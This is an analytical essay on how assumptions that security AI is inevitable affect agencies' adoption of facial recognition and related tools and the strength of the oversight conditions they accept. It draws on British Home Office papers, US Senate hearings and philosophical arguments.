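# How assumptions of inevitability shape the adoption of AI in security agencies

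## What it means to call the adoption of security AI inevitable

Police forces, border agencies and intelligence services use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise faces, transcribe recordings, sort incoming reports and search large stores of data. Officials, vendors and some critics describe the spread of these tools as inevitable. People who believe this have less reason to ask whether their agency needs a tool, and may have less reason to insist on safeguards when they buy it.

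A recent British decision shows how hard it is to tell whether this has happened. In December 2025 the Home office, the interior ministry, published an *Options assessment* (2025) with two choices for the law on police facial recognition. Ministers could keep the existing laws and regulators, an option titled "Do nothing", or create a new legal framework with a single oversight body. Police would go on using facial recognition under both. The law reform charity JUSTICE asked for another option, a pause in the roll-out of 40 camera vans until the consultation was over. Officials may have had good reasons to leave a pause out, since their own survey found that two in three people support police use. Or they may have assumed that police would use the technology whatever ministers decided, which would have produced the same list of options.

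### Four claims in one word

An inevitability claim is a statement, or an unstated premise, that an agency will adopt a tool whatever the decision-maker does. It is easy to confuse with an argument for urgency. CIA director John Ratcliffe said in 2026 that his agency "can't afford to wait" for a risk-free approach to new technology (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, former CIA analyst Schlickenmaier warns that American intelligence agencies risk becoming obsolete if they don't change. Both men are urging a choice that somebody could get wrong. That is nearly the opposite of saying there is no choice, although a hurried official may respond to both arguments in the same way.

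Even a plain statement that police AI is inevitable can mean four different things, and evidence against one may leave the others standing.

Calling the adoption of a security AI tool inevitable may mean only that someone will use it. This is already true of facial recognition. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, counted 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales using live facial recognition cameras in March 2026. To refute the claim for a newer tool, one would have to show that no agency uses it or is likely to, perhaps because it does not work. But the claim gives a particular police chief little guidance, because the use of cameras in London does not settle whether a rural force needs them.

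The chief is more likely to hear that *this agency* will use it. An agency disproves that claim by declining a tool it has the money and legal power to buy. The New York Police Department (NYPD) states in *Facial Recognition* (2026), its published impact and use policy, that it does not perform real-time facial recognition, though it compares faces to generate leads. Police Scotland and the Police Service of Northern Ireland also search stored images but do not use live facial recognition. A new chief could reverse these practices, so a refusal that has survived several years and a change of leadership is much better evidence against the claim than one from last month.

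Adding a date makes the claim easy to test, because one can check whether adoption has happened by then. Official plans for police technology do fail. MPs noted in the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) that the government had abandoned attempts to modernise the Police National Database, the records system that forces share, after the work fell short on time, cost and quality. A date also affects oversight, because an agency that believes it must deploy by the spring has little time to complete a study that is due before use.

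Finally, people may mean that nobody can undo adoption once it has happened. A withdrawal would refute this, and a large, lasting fall in use would weaken it. Detroit police used facial recognition nine times in 2025, 91 per cent less than in 2023, as Biometric Update reported in *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Three misidentifications and the lawsuits that followed had forced the department to revisit its rules. The department still has the software and defends it, so the case shows that use can shrink, but not whether a department can give the tool up.

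Proof that someone will use a tool does not show that a particular agency must. When William Dally of the chip company Nvidia told US senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", he was saying that the technology already exists. This does not establish whether a given border agency should sign a contract.

### The agencies and their tools

Police, border agencies and intelligence services differ in how much of their work outsiders can see. Police work largely in public and have to defend their methods in court. Border agencies check travellers' identities and look for people in breach of immigration law. In Britain, the Home Office's Immigration Enforcement command plans to expand its use of live cameras at ports. Intelligence services collect and analyse information mostly in secret, so the evidence about them relies heavily on speeches, strategy papers and interviews.

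Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. These cameras scanned 4.6 million faces in England and Wales in 2024, according to POST. Retrospective facial recognition compares a stored image, such as a CCTV still, with a database. British police ran 252,798 such searches that year, and the national database holds more than 16.5 million facial records. A few forces also have a phone app that lets officers check the identity of someone in front of them.

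Crime prediction software uses past records to estimate where crimes are likely to happen, or who is likely to commit them. General-purpose AI is built on large language models, and users can direct it to many tasks, such as summarising case files, by giving it written instructions. An AI agent carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction between steps. Police in Britain already use AI to triage non-emergency calls, take notes and transcribe recordings.

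### How a face match works

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image, measures its features and converts them into a numerical template. It compares this template with those of known people and gives each comparison a similarity score, which measures how alike the two faces are. The user sets a threshold between 0 and 1, and the system ignores any score below it. Some British live facial recognition systems use a threshold of 0.6.

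In live use the known people are those on the watchlist, a set of images that police normally assemble for one deployment. If a passer-by's score exceeds the threshold, the system sends an alert with both pictures, and an officer decides whether to approach the person. A false alert is one in which the passer-by is not the person on the list. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), from the professional body for police in England and Wales, gives two measures of accuracy:

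- True recognition rate = correct alerts ÷ all occasions on which someone on the watchlist passes the camera.
- False alert rate = people not on the watchlist who set off an alert ÷ everyone who passes the camera.

If ten people on the watchlist walk past and the system flags nine, the true recognition rate is 90 per cent. If a thousand people walk past and the system flags one by mistake, the false alert rate is 0.1 per cent. Immigration Enforcement defines these terms the same way in its *IE Facial Recognition Policy*.

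The error rate of facial recognition depends on whether errors are counted as a share of faces scanned or of alerts. London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which ten were wrong. Those errors were 0.0003 per cent of the faces scanned, which is the relevant rate for someone walking past the cameras. For someone whose face has just set off an alert, the relevant rate is about one in 200. Both rates are low, but neither includes the wanted people the cameras missed. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a Home Office guide, reports that the algorithm had an 89 per cent chance of recognising someone on the watchlist when the independent National Physical Laboratory tested it in 2023. The chance of wrongly flagging a person was at worst 1 in 6,000 with 10,000 images on the list. A longer list raises that chance because each extra image could accidentally resemble a passer-by.

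Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but lets more wanted people walk past, and lowering it does the reverse. The police choose the threshold, so they can tighten or loosen a safeguard by changing one number, without any new purchase or law. The same applies to retrospective searches, where the software lists the most similar stored images for a trained operator to judge.

### What counts as an oversight condition

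An oversight condition is a requirement that comes with permission to use a tool. Four kinds recur.

An impact assessment is a written study of whom a system may harm and how the agency will prevent that harm. It is valuable because it is due before the agency starts using the system, when the agency can still decide not to.

In an independent audit, a body that neither runs nor sells a system examines how it is used. The laboratory's test of the live algorithm was useful but does not meet this definition, because it measured how the software performs at given settings and could not show whom officers put on their watchlists or what they did after an alert.

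Human review requires a person to check the machine's output before anyone acts on it. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID* states that in British retrospective searches, a match is intelligence, not evidence, and investigators must compare the pictures themselves and look for corroboration. How much this protects anyone depends on how well people check. The obvious worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

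An expiry date ends permission on a set day unless someone renews it, so the case for continuing has to be made again. Under the Home Office's looser plan for its new framework, the rules would run for at least three years before officials considered whether to conduct a review.

A condition is attached when a binding text, such as a statute, a contract or a force's policy, requires it for the use in question, so announcing one is not enough. In November 2026 the Home Office announced, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a watchdog that could seek court injunctions to stop forces using the technology. Thirteen days later William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, asked in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) which oversight mechanisms would go into primary legislation and whether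 the new body would have enough resources. The bill had not yet reached Parliament, so the watchdog was still only promised, although forces were already using the cameras.

A condition counts as kept when there is evidence that people followed it for as long as they used the tool. According to BridgeDetroit, Detroit's rules treat a match only as a lead, prohibit arrests based on a match alone, and require weekly reports to the city's police oversight board. These rules show that the city set conditions, but checking whether police kept them requires the reports and the arrest files behind them.

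A condition is abandoned when an agency removes, suspends, weakens or ignores it but keeps using the tool. If the agency also stops using the tool, the safeguard is no longer needed. In 2024, after learning that their retrospective facial recognition system produced more false matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under, British police chiefs raised the match threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias. They reversed the decision the following month, as Liberty Investigates revealed in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Forces had complained of losing investigative leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had dropped from 56 to 14 per cent, according to DESIblitz, a news site citing the Guardian. The forces' desire for leads is enough to explain the reversal, without any belief that the technology was inevitable.

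### The suspected chain and its rivals

The worry about inevitability claims is that decision-makers who assume adoption is coming will stop considering refusal, a pause or a limited trial. Once they have ruled out refusal, they may accept weaker conditions or stop enforcing existing ones.

Scholars have argued for the early part of this sequence. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that institutions deploy AI in policing and other fields as if its arrival were inevitable rather than a political choice, and that such stories narrow the range of rules people think possible. A study of US Senate hearings, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), describes how Senator Richard Blumenthal's belief in inevitability led him to treat a pause in AI development as unfeasible. Both works rest on close reading of what people said, which can show that an argument depends on a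 premise but not what later happened to an audit requirement.

The least secure step in the argument is the one from fewer options to weaker conditions. Someone who thinks a technology is coming anyway may want strict rules for exactly that reason, and the British government's position can be read this way. In its response to the consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), it undertakes both to support the adoption of new biometric tools and to create an independent body with powers to enforce standards. If that body is created with those powers, Britain will have ruled out stopping while strengthening its conditions. An agency may also buy a tool first and call it inevitable afterwards, in which case the claim excuses the purchase but did not cause it.

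Five other explanations could account for the same purchases, and for many of the same lapses in oversight.

| Explanation | Why the agency adopts | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | A law requires the tool or the task it performs | Agencies under the law adopt; similar agencies outside it do not |
| Money | Central funds pay for this tool and not for alternatives | Adoption follows the funding and stalls when it ends |
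| Workload | Staff cannot get through the work by hand | Overstretched agencies adopt first and drop tools that save no time |
| Vendor marketing | Sellers' trials and promises persuade the buyer | Purchases follow sales campaigns; officials repeat sellers' figures |
| Measured benefit | Tests show that the tool works | Evaluation comes before purchase; poor results end use |

Several of these are visible in Britain at once. The government has committed £115 million over three years to police AI and automation, and a separate £11 million to triple the number of live camera vans. It expects AI to free six million policing hours a year. Workload is also a factor in intelligence work. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* that the cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, said AI tools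 can speed up work that takes days or weeks. Private companies such as NEC, Cognitec and Idemia supply most of the face-matching software and have an interest in its spread.

Claims of measured benefit need the most care, because agencies nearly always make them. The Home Office reports that a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the previous year. The arrests are some direct evidence of benefit. The fall in crime is much weaker evidence, because the announcement does not compare Croydon with similar places without cameras, where crime may also have fallen.

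These explanations can also be true together. A law that requires a border agency to collect face images makes adoption close to inevitable for the agency's managers, but the decision still belongs to the legislators, who chose the law and can amend it. Funding can have a similar effect when a ministry buys the vans and a force only has to accept them. An inevitability claim is easiest to isolate in an agency that has no mandate, earmarked funds, large backlog or good results, but whose leaders still treat the purchase as settled.

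## Theory: how expecting adoption can bring it about and weaken its conditions

Philosophers, sociologists and lawyers have described several ways that expecting a tool to arrive could lead an agency to buy it or to accept weaker oversight. Many of them were writing about other subjects, such as company mergers or chemical weapons, so their arguments need some adjusting to apply to a police force.

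### Rivals who expect each other to go ahead

A self-fulfilling belief comes true partly because people hold it. Suppose each of several companies expects its rivals to build a technology even if it stays out. Each company then builds the technology too, because staying out would mean losing to its rivals without preventing the technology from being built. Each company's investment confirms what the others expected, and they invest more.

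Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find this loop in the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks. They trace it to the computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build superintelligent machines, because the winner had so much to gain. They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. If a technology doesn't work, though, the race that this belief motivates will produce little besides spending.

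*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes the same loop in a hypothetical case where companies create digital copies of human brains and mistreat them for fear of falling behind. If every company reasons this way, they create the competition they fear, and their reason for the mistreatment would weaken if they all refused to reason like this. The paper concedes that this may not settle whether the reasoning is acceptable, because a single company that is right about its rivals cannot end the race by ignoring them.

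Intelligence services fit this model best, because they have foreign rivals and some talk of an arms race. Police forces fit it badly, because a force in one county loses nothing when the force next door buys cameras, although its chief may not want to look out of date. The companies that sell to police do compete, and their expectations about each other may drive what they offer.

Officials can also mistake beliefs about the future for evidence. Fisher and Severini point out that Nick Bostrom's influential book *Superintelligence* (2014) took its dates for human-level AI from surveys of experts. In the more recent survey, only 31 per cent of those asked replied, and about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. People who already took the idea seriously were probably more likely to answer. A police chief who learns about the future of facial recognition from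 its sellers and early adopters has a similar problem, because these sources are likely to believe in the technology already.

### Inevitability as a justification

Technological determinism is the theory that technology develops along its own path and changes society in predictable ways. Historians and sociologists have collected much evidence against it, including many cases of people using tools in ways their makers never intended. But it survives outside universities, so the sociologist Sally Wyatt, in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008), urges scholars to take it seriously. One form she distinguishes is justificatory determinism, which people in charge use to defend their decisions.

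Leonardi and Jackson (2004), in *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers*, collected nearly 250 news articles, along with speeches and press releases, about Qwest's merger with US West and AOL's merger with Time Warner. In both cases, executives presented the merger as something that technological change required. Anyone who objected then seemed to be opposing progress instead of a management decision, and the alternatives dropped out of the discussion. Leonardi and Jackson call this "discursive closure".

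The Qwest case shows how much a story of inevitability can hide. US West was a telephone company more than 120 years old with 25 million customers, while Qwest was five years old and had none. Analysts said the two had incompatible technologies and cultures, yet Qwest's technology and culture replaced those of US West. Leonardi and Jackson argue that Qwest used the assumption of determinism to wipe out the older company's identity. They document well how executives talked, but they had no comparison group of mergers that leaders defended in some other way. They also mention that Qwest could afford the purchase because its share price was inflated, which might have been enough to produce the same outcome without any story.

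Investors in police tools can also present adoption as inevitable. Clearview AI makes a facial recognition app popular with police. According to the American magazine Reason (2024), David Scalzo, an early investor in the company, told the journalist Kashmir Hill that "you can't ban technology", even if it might lead to a dystopian future. The only reason he gave was that information constantly increases.

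Scholars disagree about how talk of inevitability affects oversight conditions. The Technology and Society essay *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* suggests that it leaves people to choose only "guardrails". On that view, conditions survive and may even get more attention, but nobody asks whether to have the technology or how to design it. The legal scholar Ryan Calo is more pessimistic. *A Method for the Madness of Tech Law* (Gervais, 2026), a review of Calo's book, describes his idea of a "technological fog", a set of misconceptions that make technology seem inevitable, hide the people responsible and frustrate regulation itself. If Calo is right, talk of inevitability should weaken the guardrails too.

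### "If we don't, someone else will"

Some officials may dislike a tool and still buy it because they think refusing would change nothing. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says, truthfully, that someone else will take the job if he turns it down.

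Few people are convinced when a hired killer argues that someone else would do the job if he didn't. But Glover thought this argument was very hard to refute for anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences, because the consequences seem the same either way.

A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, rejects this because a fair description of the scientist's act has to include the fact that someone equally qualified would otherwise take the job. The question then becomes what would happen if qualified scientists took such jobs whenever this was true, and the answer is that nothing would change. Other philosophers tried leaving some facts about other people's behaviour out of the description. Glover objects that this can lead to disaster. For example, a country in a nuclear stand-off might disarm because it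 would be good if every country did, and a rival might then destroy it.

Glover gives more weight to side effects. A scientist who refuses weapons work can look for useful research instead, which the replacement would probably never have done. Refusing on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues, and the scientist can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. For example, when people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. But he admits that side effects don't always favour refusal. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have good reason to take the job.

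Glover has a separate argument for harms that build up from tiny contributions. He imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager could notice what any one bandit took, but all the villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm, which is one lunch, as before. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

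The argument is weaker for a police chief than for the scientist. The laboratory will fill the post and make the weapons if the scientist refuses, but no other force will automatically scan faces in a town whose chief declines live facial recognition. The chief may expect a successor or a minister to bring the cameras in later, but that forecast depends on particular people and could be wrong. Divisibility applies to the wider effects. One force's purchase adds a little to the supplier's revenue and to the public's familiarity with cameras, so the force has a share in whatever harm or benefit follows from them.

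The assumption of inevitability is sometimes correct. In *Two AI Truths and a Lie*, the American law professor Woodrow Hartzog (2024) notes that Google kept facial recognition out of its services because it feared the tool's dangers, while Clearview AI and PimEyes went ahead. Google's restraint did not keep the technology off the market, but it did keep it out of the products Google controlled.

Institutions also run a risk by accepting the argument, even when it is sound. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College lecture notes on Glover's essay, explains that if people came to believe that harmful acts are fine when they make no difference, they would use bad versions of the argument to excuse all sorts of terrible behaviour. The chief's forecast about a successor could easily become one of these bad versions.

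### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

An agency that is sure it will adopt a tool has little reason to find out whether it should while changing course is still easy. It may do an impact assessment as a formality, or postpone it until there is "real" evidence from use, by which time the tool is in place. An expiry date is useful because the agency commits at the outset to a later review, before anyone has become attached to the system.

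The other half of Collingridge's dilemma is that people who write rules early know very little about the new technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an American law article, describes how people have reflexively called for new statutes and agencies in response to new tools, from the printing press to generative AI. Someone who worries about such reflexive lawmaking can reasonably prefer to wait, without thinking that adoption is inevitable.

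Late changes are difficult partly because of lock-in, in which a system becomes harder to leave the more it is used. A force that buys facial recognition trains its staff, rewrites its procedures and converts its stored images into templates. Suppliers generally use their own template formats, so changing supplier means processing the images again. Detectives also get out of practice at the older methods. The supplier knows all this when the contract comes up for renewal, and the force is in a worse position to demand an independent audit than before it first signed.

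*The Stories We Govern By* reports a study by Bareis and Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such political visions also reinforce themselves, because investments need to produce returns and promises need to be kept.

Lock-in can happen even if no one believed at the start that adoption was inevitable. A force can become dependent on a system it bought as an experiment, so an official who says five years later that the force can't do without it may be right.

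People also get used to new tools. Hartzog describes a cycle in which a company announces a tool that many people find creepy, critics protest, the company reassures them, and people wince a little when they first encounter it. The company or government then keeps going until the tool seems normal. Lawmakers may add "a few procedural hurdles like impact assessments", but he thinks these do not break the cycle.

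Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024) argue in *Privacy Nicks* that the limits technology law sets on surveillance depend on how much privacy people expect. Each small loss of privacy, which they call a nick, is too minor for the law to address. But people adjust to each one and expect less privacy, so the legal limits loosen. An oversight condition based on what the public reasonably expects could weaken in this way without anybody repealing it.

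Habituation is hard to tell from informed approval. The Home Office's finding that two in three people support police use of facial recognition could reflect either. Distinguishing them would require surveying the same people before and after cameras arrived, to see whether their view of the benefits had changed or only their sense of what is normal.

### A committee's choice, in numbers

A small calculation with made-up numbers illustrates how a belief about adoption can determine what conditions a committee asks for.

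A committee is negotiating over a surveillance tool. It can accept weak oversight conditions, an outcome it values at −2, or insist on strong ones. Insisting succeeds with probability 0.3, and the committee values the tool with strong conditions at +4. If insisting fails, there is a probability *p* that the tool is adopted anyway with no conditions, which the committee values at −6. Otherwise the tool isn't adopted, which it values at 0.

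The expected value of insisting is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability:

0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × (*p* × −6) = 1.2 − 4.2*p*

| Committee's belief that the tool will arrive anyway (*p*) | Value of insisting | Value of accepting weak conditions | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.48 | −2 | Insist |
| 0.76 | about −2 | −2 | About equal |
| 0.95 | −2.79 | −2 | Accept |

Two committees with the same values and bargaining power will therefore choose differently if one thinks adoption is fairly likely and the other thinks it is nearly certain.

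The committee loses by misjudging the probability in either direction. If the true probability is 0.4 but the committee believes 0.95, it accepts −2 when insisting was worth −0.48, a loss of 1.52. If the truth is 0.95 and the committee believes 0.4, it loses 0.79 by holding out. People both overestimate and underestimate how far a technology will spread. Fisher and Severini recall that the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a growth curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent. Adoption in the United States has since reached about 92 per cent.

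The result depends heavily on two of the made-up numbers. One is how bad it is to fail. If the committee could insist, fail and still fall back on the weak conditions, insisting would be worth 1.2 − 1.4*p*. That is never less than −0.2, the value of the weak conditions, so the committee should always insist. The inevitability claim is a reason for caution only if insisting risks an outcome much worse than the weak conditions.

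The other factor is the chance that insisting succeeds. If it is above 0.4, insisting is better than accepting even when the committee is certain that the tool will come. Belief should therefore matter most for committees with little power, such as a local board dealing with equipment that a ministry has already paid for. An agency that signs its own contracts can usually write in the conditions it wants or walk away. If it accepts weak conditions, money or workload is a more likely explanation than its beliefs.

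A committee's chance of getting strong conditions may depend on what other committees do. If most settle for weak conditions, suppliers have less reason to offer strong ones, and the next committee to insist on them is more likely to fail.

### When expecting adoption leads to stricter rules

The same example shows how an inevitability claim can encourage rules. Suppose the committee could also stay out of the matter, in which case the tool would be adopted without conditions with probability *p*. The committee's expected payoff from staying out is then −6*p*. If it thinks adoption is unlikely, say *p* = 0.2, that payoff is −1.2, and weak conditions look unattractive. At *p* = 0.95 the payoff is −5.7, and weak conditions look much better. As the committee becomes surer that the tool is coming, it becomes keener to have some rules and less willing to hold out for strong ones.

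A legislature, by contrast, can change *p*. In *Two AI Truths and a Lie*, Hartzog predicts that companies will take all the data they can, that people will get used to it, and that the claim that this is for their benefit will be a lie. But he says these dynamics will be inevitable "unless lawmakers intervene", and concludes that lawmakers should go beyond transparency and consent and impose substantive duties on companies and rules on how they design their products.

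Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger go further on facial recognition. They describe their view as a soft form of determinism, in which incentives, human nature and the ease of using a tool push technology in predictable directions without making it unstoppable. They expect facial recognition to spread until it destroys obscurity, the protection people have when information about them is hard to find or interpret. Someone walking through a crowd has this protection, even though anyone can see them.

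Hartzog and Selinger's *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* compares the technology to the Trojan horse because it comes with attractive uses, such as finding missing people and replacing passwords. It argues that people who unlock phones and board planes with their faces come to accept riskier uses. Hartzog's *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* adds that current American law makes mass surveillance "nearly inevitable" and that only prohibition can stop it. Critics object that a total ban would prevent governments from using the technology in emergencies. Selinger and Hartzog answer that even emergency use is too dangerous, because people would get used to the exception and it would gradually become the rule.

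If the pressures are strong enough to weaken ordinary regulation, they may also be strong enough to weaken a ban. Selinger and Hartzog could best answer that people can't get used to something they never encounter, so a ban would protect the public's resistance to surveillance, which a permit system would not. This is plausible, but it depends on habituation being the main cause of the spread. If the main cause is police demand for leads, a ban would face the same pressure after the first serious crime that the software might have solved.

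The prediction also involves a long series of steps, from unlocking phones to constant tracking. If there are five steps, each 80 per cent likely once the previous one has happened, the chance of reaching the last is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). Selinger and Hartzog could reply that 80 per cent is too low for the later steps, because each step makes people more accepting of the next. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the size of the danger is largely a matter of judgement.

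Individual organisations do cut back on surveillance, although Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan write that it "has never deviated from increased exposure". Their claim may be true of society as a whole. But Detroit's police cut their searches sharply, and Meta shut down the system that recognised faces in Facebook photos and deleted more than a billion face prints. However, Hartzog cites Hill's report that a Meta spokesman would not rule out putting facial recognition in the company's smart glasses.

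A ban would also give up benefits, such as arrests of wanted people, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how large the benefits are and how likely the feared outcome is. Someone who accepts the forecast but thinks the benefits are large could reasonably choose strict conditions instead. So we can't tell which policy an official will favour just from their belief that facial recognition will spread. Their choice also depends heavily on whether they think that they, or someone they can persuade, could still stop it.

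### How often it happens

These theories don't show how often an inevitability claim has changed a decision. Glover's cases are imaginary, Leonardi and Jackson studied two mergers, and Hartzog chose examples that illustrate his argument. Counting how often officials use the word "inevitable" would not show this either, because some use it to defend choices they made for other reasons, and others act on the assumption without writing it down.

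To estimate the effect, a researcher would need to find agencies with similar budgets, legal duties and bargaining power but different expectations about adoption, and compare the conditions they obtained. The expectations would have to be on record before the purchase, since afterwards almost any agency can find reasons why it had no choice.

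## Documents and speeches: where the assumption appears in official decisions

Ministries and police chiefs usually explain publicly why they want a technology, often before they buy it, so their papers and speeches are a good place to look for what they expected beforehand. An official can state outright that adoption is coming, or imply it by offering only choices that include the tool. Arguing that a tool is useful is different, because poor results could prove the argument wrong.

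In the recent British debate about facial recognition, ministers and police leaders have mostly argued that the technology is useful and have taken its existing use for granted. Outright claims of inevitability are easier to find among American legislators and technology companies.

### Histories of official enthusiasm

Facial recognition had official backers long before it worked well. Computer scientists have been developing it since the 1960s. *Our Biometric Future* (Gates, 2011) studies the technology through news stories, press releases, policy statements and publicity kits. Gates concluded that companies, police and state security agencies were all convinced it was necessary, and that their priorities were driving its development. In a review of the book, Jonathan Sterne of McGill University noted that the technology had political effects even though it did not work very well. If so,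 vendor marketing and the security measures that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 could explain the early enthusiasm, but measured benefit cannot.

An agency can believe that a tool is necessary without believing that it is inevitable, because it may fail to get what it needs. Gates argued that the future of facial recognition was open to challenge. Her sources are also biased. Companies write publicity kits to persuade, so the kits are better evidence of how sellers wanted the technology to look than of why a particular agency bought it.

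Singler (2025), in the Finnish-language article *Reaaliaikainen kasvojentunnistus ja teknologiset kuvitelmat Ison-Britannian kriminaalipolitiikassa*, traced how live facial recognition was discussed in British parliamentary debates from 2009 to 2025. The article draws on the sociology of expectations, which studies how predictions about technology affect what people do in the present. Warnings about an Orwellian surveillance society were once more prominent than optimistic visions, but the AI boom has helped reverse this, and police use has grown. Singler also found that these visions provoked critical debate by drawing attention to the technology's politics, and that outside events and research findings influenced policy too. Since optimism and police use grew together, it isn't possible to tell from the debates alone which led to the other.

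### The US Senate hearings

Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* examines six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach grouped passages from the hearings by theme to find ideas about AI that senators and witnesses shared. Three recurred: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values.

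Some speakers stated the assumption directly. Senator Cory Booker, using the same image as William Dally of Nvidia, told the first hearing that there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Leach also finds the assumption in testimony that never states it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a choice between giving society time to come to grips with the technology and building a powerful system in secret, then releasing it all at once. He did not mention not building it.

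Leach explains why Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, dismissed a pause, and this is the closest the study comes to showing that a belief influenced a decision. Leach uses the word "unstoppable", but Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI development to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers.

His remark is a forecast, which is odd from a legislator, who has some power to change the outcome. Leach concludes that the senator had given up on legislation that would slow AI or meaningfully shape it. The quotation supports the part about slowing it, but his complaint about the missing law enforcers suggests that he wanted more rules, so he had not obviously given up on shaping it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) similarly predicts that police will adopt general-purpose AI, while arguing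 that the conditions for using it responsibly don't yet exist.

Leach quotes representative examples but does not count how many statements fell under each theme or contradicted it. A count might have shown how many others shared the view of one witness, Woodrow Hartzog, that lawmakers can change the course of technology. The hearings dealt with AI in general, including its effects on journalism and elections, so they show how some legislators talk about the technology but not what a police force or border agency assumes when it signs a contract.

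Leach also notices that the companies contradicted themselves when they told senators that AI was inevitable, yet so fragile that heavy regulation might stall it. If regulation can stall AI, its spread depends on what lawmakers do.

### Two options for British police

The options assessment that the Home Office published in December 2025 does not state that facial recognition is inevitable. The title of its "Do nothing" option is ordinary, because British government appraisals conventionally include a baseline option with this name, which means doing nothing new.

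Officials prefer the other option, a new legal framework. They say police already have a legal basis for using facial recognition, but the current law "does not give the police sufficient confidence to use it at significantly greater scale". Police forces told them that legal worries were holding back use. Officials expect a clearer law to increase use, which they expect to lead to more arrests. They also expect the law to reassure the public, and a new code could forbid particular deployments. Neither option is meant to reduce use overall.

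Ministers took only the existing level of police AI use as given here, and treated expansion as a goal that depended on them rather than as inevitable. Officials warn that without government intervention, police may fail to make the best use of the available technology. One of their objectives is to match the government's wider AI plan, which calls for regulation that fuels "fast, wide and safe" adoption. Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025) records that, on the day the consultation opened, the government told Parliament it wanted to support the adoption of facial recognition. Ministers would not need to support adoption if they thought it would happen anyway.

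The wording of the questions in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), which the Home Office put to the public, also suggests that officials assume police will use the technologies. Officials ask when, "if at all", police should be able to run face searches on other government databases, which might include passport photographs. They don't include "if at all" when they ask about cameras in the street. They explain that the questions focus on the ways, purposes and circumstances in which police can or should use the technologies. A respondent who thinks there are no such circumstances would have to say so in the comment box.

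Officials may have left a pause off the list of options because they had defined the problem as a complicated body of law, which a pause would not simplify. This would explain the omission without any belief about the future, although someone still had to choose that definition.

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines 22 documents from three cases, including Detroit's facial recognition programme. It counts a claim as missing from an official text only if community documents, public testimony or advocacy records in the same collection contain it. This is a good rule because it helps stop researchers from reading whatever they expect into omissions. A second researcher coded all 22 documents independently.

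Under this rule, the omission of a pause from the options assessment is weak evidence. The assessment is dated 30 October 2025, and JUSTICE and Statewatch, a London group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, both asked for a pause after the consultation had opened. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* asked the government to halt the roll-out until better protections were in place, and described expansion as happening only "if a decision is taken".

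The government's reply is more telling, because officials had received these requests by then. The introduction to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) acknowledges "differing views on how a future framework should be constituted". This describes a disagreement about how to write the rules, but Statewatch and JUSTICE also disputed whether the roll-out should continue in the meantime.

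### The reasons the Home Office gives

The Home Office gives reasons for expansion that are unrelated to inevitability. It wants to relieve pressure on police resources, and it expects faster identification of suspects to help meet its goal of halving knife crime and violence against women and girls within a decade.

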